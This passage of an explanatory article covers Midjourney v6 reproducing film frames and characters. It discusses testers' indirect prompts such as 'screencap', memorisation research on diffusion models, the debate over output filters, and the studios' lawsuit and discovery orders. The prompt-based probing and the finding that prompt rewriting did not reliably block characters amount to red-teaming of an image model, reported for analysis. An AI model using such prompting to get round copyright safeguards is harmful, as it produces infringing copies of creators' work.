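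Pictures of characters are weaker evidence about the training data than near-copies, because only a near-copy points to one particular picture. If v6 draws a recognisable Minion, it must have learned from pictures of Minions, but those could have been posters, fan drawings or photos of toys.

Midjourney has come close to conceding that its training data included film frames. It told the court that it had trained on billions of publicly available images, and that "only a small fraction" of them "may contain individual frames" from the studios' films and shows. Even a small fraction could be a large number. If there were two billion images and one in 10,000 was a frame, the training data would include 200,000 frames.

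### How often image models copy

Southen's images cannot show how often Midjourney copies its training data, but researchers have measured a rate for Stable Diffusion. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues, examined 350,000 of the most repeated images in that model's training data. An automatic test confirmed 94 as memorised, or about one in 3,700. The researchers had chosen the images most likely to be memorised, so the rate for ordinary training images was surely much lower. But their test was strict and might well have missed a copy with the lighting changed, like Southen's Joker.

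Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, used a looser standard that also counted copied objects and backgrounds. They prompted Stable Diffusion with random captions from its training data and compared the results with 12 million training images. About 1.9 per cent of the generated images exceeded their similarity threshold. They searched less than 1 per cent of the training data, so they probably missed some matches. But training captions should make copying more likely than the prompts people normally type.

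The two figures differ so much partly because one counts training images and the other counts generated images, and partly because the researchers defined a copy differently. Neither rate applies to v6, which is a different model with different training data.

More recent work has concentrated on why models memorise, as in Kim and colleagues' 2025 proof, and on how to stop them, as in two 2026 papers, one by Joo and colleagues and the other titled *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*. Outsiders studying Midjourney cannot use methods that alter a model's internals, because they do not have the model.

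### The argument over output filters

In January 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Generative AI’s end-run around copyright won’t be resolved by the courts* that output similarity was "a distraction". They said the real injustice was taking creative people's work for training without paying them. In their view, AI companies could stop producing near-copies and carry on as before, but most would probably close at once if they had to license all their training data. Two months later Kapoor joined Southen in proposing the safe harbour for testers.

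They also thought copying in outputs was easy to fix with an output filter, a separate program that checks each picture before the user sees it and blocks any that match protected material. They gave GPT-4 nine of Marcus and Southen's Midjourney images, and it recognised the characters in all of them, so they concluded that a filter for copyrighted characters would be "trivial" to build.

In *No, multimodal ChatGPT is not going to “trivially” solve Generative AI's copyright problems*, Marcus replied for himself and Southen that the nine images were easy because the two had deliberately picked some of the most famous examples they could find. Southen then spent about 45 minutes giving ChatGPT harder Midjourney images. It identified some, was vague about others and got at least one completely wrong. It also struggled with a piece of Southen's own art for *Jupiter Ascending*, which took $184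 million at the box office.

A 45-minute test with no published score is weak evidence, but it shows that nine successes did not settle the matter. It also tested only one kind of filter. Asking a chatbot to name a picture's source depends on the source being famous, so the otter example is a good objection to that method. Narayanan and Kapoor had also proposed checking whether an output closely matched an image in the training data. The otter example is a weaker objection to this check, because a company can match an unknown photographer's otter as easily as Mario, provided it has kept the photograph.

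A search may miss a copy that changes the lighting or borrows only part of a picture, and a match doesn't show who owns the original or whether the company had permission to use it. Marcus also raised the problems of false alarms and running costs. False alarms could be serious because most images are not copies. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every million generated images were near-copies, and a filter caught 99 per cent of them while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of everything else. It would block 99 copies and about 10,000 pictures that weren't copies, so a filter that is right 99 per cent of the time could still annoy a lot of subscribers.

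Luxi He and colleagues found in 2025 that rewriting users' prompts, one of the protections OpenAI used with DALL-E, did not reliably keep characters out of the pictures. It worked better combined with an instruction telling the model what to avoid. They tested only well-known characters and did not test output filters. Disney and Universal told the court that other AI services already screen finished images before showing them, but gave no error rates. There is good reason to think that companies can reduce the copying of famous characters, but little evidence either way about obscure photographs.

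The disagreement about harm is harder to settle with a test. Southen told Plunkett in 2025 that his income had fallen by more than half in two years. He didn't show that image generators were the cause, but if they were, a perfect output filter would not restore the lost work. On that point, his experience fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

### How the studios used Southen's work

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025 in federal court in Los Angeles. They alleged that the company infringed their copyrights by copying their works for training and by supplying subscribers with pictures of their characters. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) noted that most earlier suits against AI developers had focused on training.

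The studios' lawyers relied mainly on their own examples rather than Southen's. Their complaint presented 31 of them, each with a prompt and the resulting image, before mentioning him. Twenty-nine of the prompts named a character or franchise, such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX". The other two were "Pixar", which produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.*, and "Superhero fight scene", which produced Spider-Man. Eleven of the 31 asked for a screencap or screenshot, much as Southen and others had done in 2023.

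The lawyers then credited Marcus and Southen by name and reproduced images from their article. These included pictures the lawyers described as copies of stills from *Avengers: Infinity War*, followed by the results of eight prompts that named no character. The prompt "screencap" returned Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen*, and "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" returned the Minions.

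Southen's work gave the studios the *Infinity War* pictures, the only ones in the complaint that the lawyers describe as copies of particular film stills. Nearly all the indirect prompts in the complaint came from him and Marcus. *Joker* and *Dune*, which produced his best-known matches, are not among the examples, presumably because neither Disney nor Universal owns them.

The complaint attaches two letters from the studios' law firm to David Holz, one sent for Disney on 4 November 2024 and the other for Universal on 30 May 2025. Both cite the article as support for the lawyers' own tests and quote its "all but certain" conclusion about v6. Plunkett reported that letters "between Disney and Midjourney" cited the article several times, but both letters came from the studios' side, and one was for Universal. Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter and, according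 to the studios, never gave a fuller reply. It did not answer Universal, which sued 12 days after writing.

The lawyers slightly misrepresented the article. They ended their quotation before the remark about licensing, and they wrote that Marcus and Southen had "aptly described these as 'plagiaristic outputs'", although "these" were images the lawyers had collected themselves. This error matters more in Universal's letter, because its lawyers had been testing version 7 and the article was about version 6.

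Southen had hoped all along that the studios, especially Disney, would notice the work, but he told Plunkett he never knew whether they had. Disney's letter shows that its lawyers were using the work seven months before the lawsuit. Southen is not a party to the case.

Like Marcus and Southen, the studios argued in their complaint that Midjourney must have been trained on their works because it can generate their characters. They went further by claiming that the model itself contains "copies" in the legal sense. In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that both sides filed that October, the studios said there was "no question" about the training. They also quoted Holz's remark that v6 was trained from scratch, to argue that each major version involved a new round of copying. Memorisation research supports the claim that a model can contain a copy of a picture it reproduces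 almost exactly, but gives much less support to the claim that it contains every film whose characters it can draw.

### Midjourney's defence

Midjourney answered the studios' lawsuit on 6 August 2025. It said that training was fair use and compared it to the way people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns instead of memorising individual works. A commenter on Marcus's first post had offered much the same defence. The near-copies are an exception to both accounts because they closely reproduce individual film frames.

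Midjourney cited two rulings from June 2025, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which judges called AI training highly or "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it puts the originals to a new purpose. Both cases were about books and text generators, and the writers who sued had not shown that the products gave users substantial copies of their books. The studios can point to pictures that Midjourney gave users, so the rulings may help the company less than they first appear to.

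On outputs, Midjourney argued that it makes images only "at the direction of its users", who may have lawful reasons for drawing a famous character, such as parody or fan art. It said it could not know whether a picture infringed unless the copyright owner complained and explained how someone was using it. This argument is fair for a prompt such as "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star" but less convincing for an indirect one such as "animated toys".

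Midjourney also accused the studios of a double standard, because dozens of its subscribers had signed up with the studios' corporate email addresses. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the company later demanded the studios' internal records on AI. Southen had anticipated some of this when he told Plunkett that studios were pursuing AI for themselves, and that even a studio training on its own films would probably need a base model built from billions of other people's images. Judge John Kronstadt suggested at a hearing that the studios' own use of copyrighted works could be relevant to Midjourney's fair use defence, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*.

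Warner Bros. sued Midjourney on 4 September 2025. Two months later, the three studios and Midjourney filed the *Joint Stipulation to Consolidate Cases* (2025), asking the court to join the cases. Kronstadt approved the request on 4 November, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. The case now includes Warner Bros., which released *Joker* and *Dune*, the films that gave Southen his most striking results.

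### Opening the training data

On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement between the studios and Midjourney on how the company would hand over the data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8, including version 6. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes the terms. Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the datasets and transfer a complete copy, with captions and other accompanying information, to cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts. A named person must also swear that the company left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath.

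The experts could then look for the *Infinity War* frames directly. If they found them, they could count the duplicates, read the captions and perhaps trace the websites the pictures came from. They could also check whether the frames that v6 reproduced were the ones that appeared most often, as the research on Stable Diffusion would predict. The findings need not become public unless they come out in court filings or at trial. In the artists' separate case, Midjourney had reported by January 2026 that it had "substantially completed" handing over the relevant training data, according to the *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Man Statement* (2026).

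The training data cannot show how often v6 produced copies for its users, but another court order may help with that. ACEDS's *Disney v Midjourney When the Gen AI Output Is the Evidence*, a post from an association of electronic-evidence specialists, explains that Midjourney must search its records of past image requests for agreed keywords. A hash function then turns each matching record's ID into an apparently random number, and the company hands over the 385 records with the lowest numbers, so neither side can pick the examples that suit it.

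By the standard formula, a margin of error of five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires a sample of 385 (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², rounded up). This would give a much better estimate than Southen's selected hits could, but only for requests containing the keywords. If the keywords are mostly characters' names, the sample would miss prompts like "animated toys", which matter most for accidental copying.

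Midjourney also sought the prompts the studios had tried that did not generate material in the complaint. On 15 June 2026 the court refused to make the studios disclose them, as Rebecca Tushnet (2026) reports in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. As with Southen's examples, nobody outside therefore knows how many attempts the studios' examples took. That number matters for judging how far copying threatens the market for the originals, which is one of the fair use factors. It does not affect whether a particular picture infringes, and the studios can seek up to $150,000 for each work infringed, however many copies Midjourney made of it.

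Among other remedies, the studios asked the court to stop Midjourney from offering its service without "appropriate copyright protection measures", a fix Narayanan and Kapoor considered easy. If the studios win on outputs but lose on training, Midjourney could add filters and keep training on scraped pictures, which is close to the outcome the two researchers warned would be a hollow victory for creators.

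The parties agreed to private mediation, with a deadline of 19 August 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025). In July, Midjourney asked Kronstadt to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing a Supreme Court decision from March that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors listed the motion as undecided on 17 October 2026. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the studios can still argue that the company itself infringed their copyrights, both by training its models and by generating the pictures.
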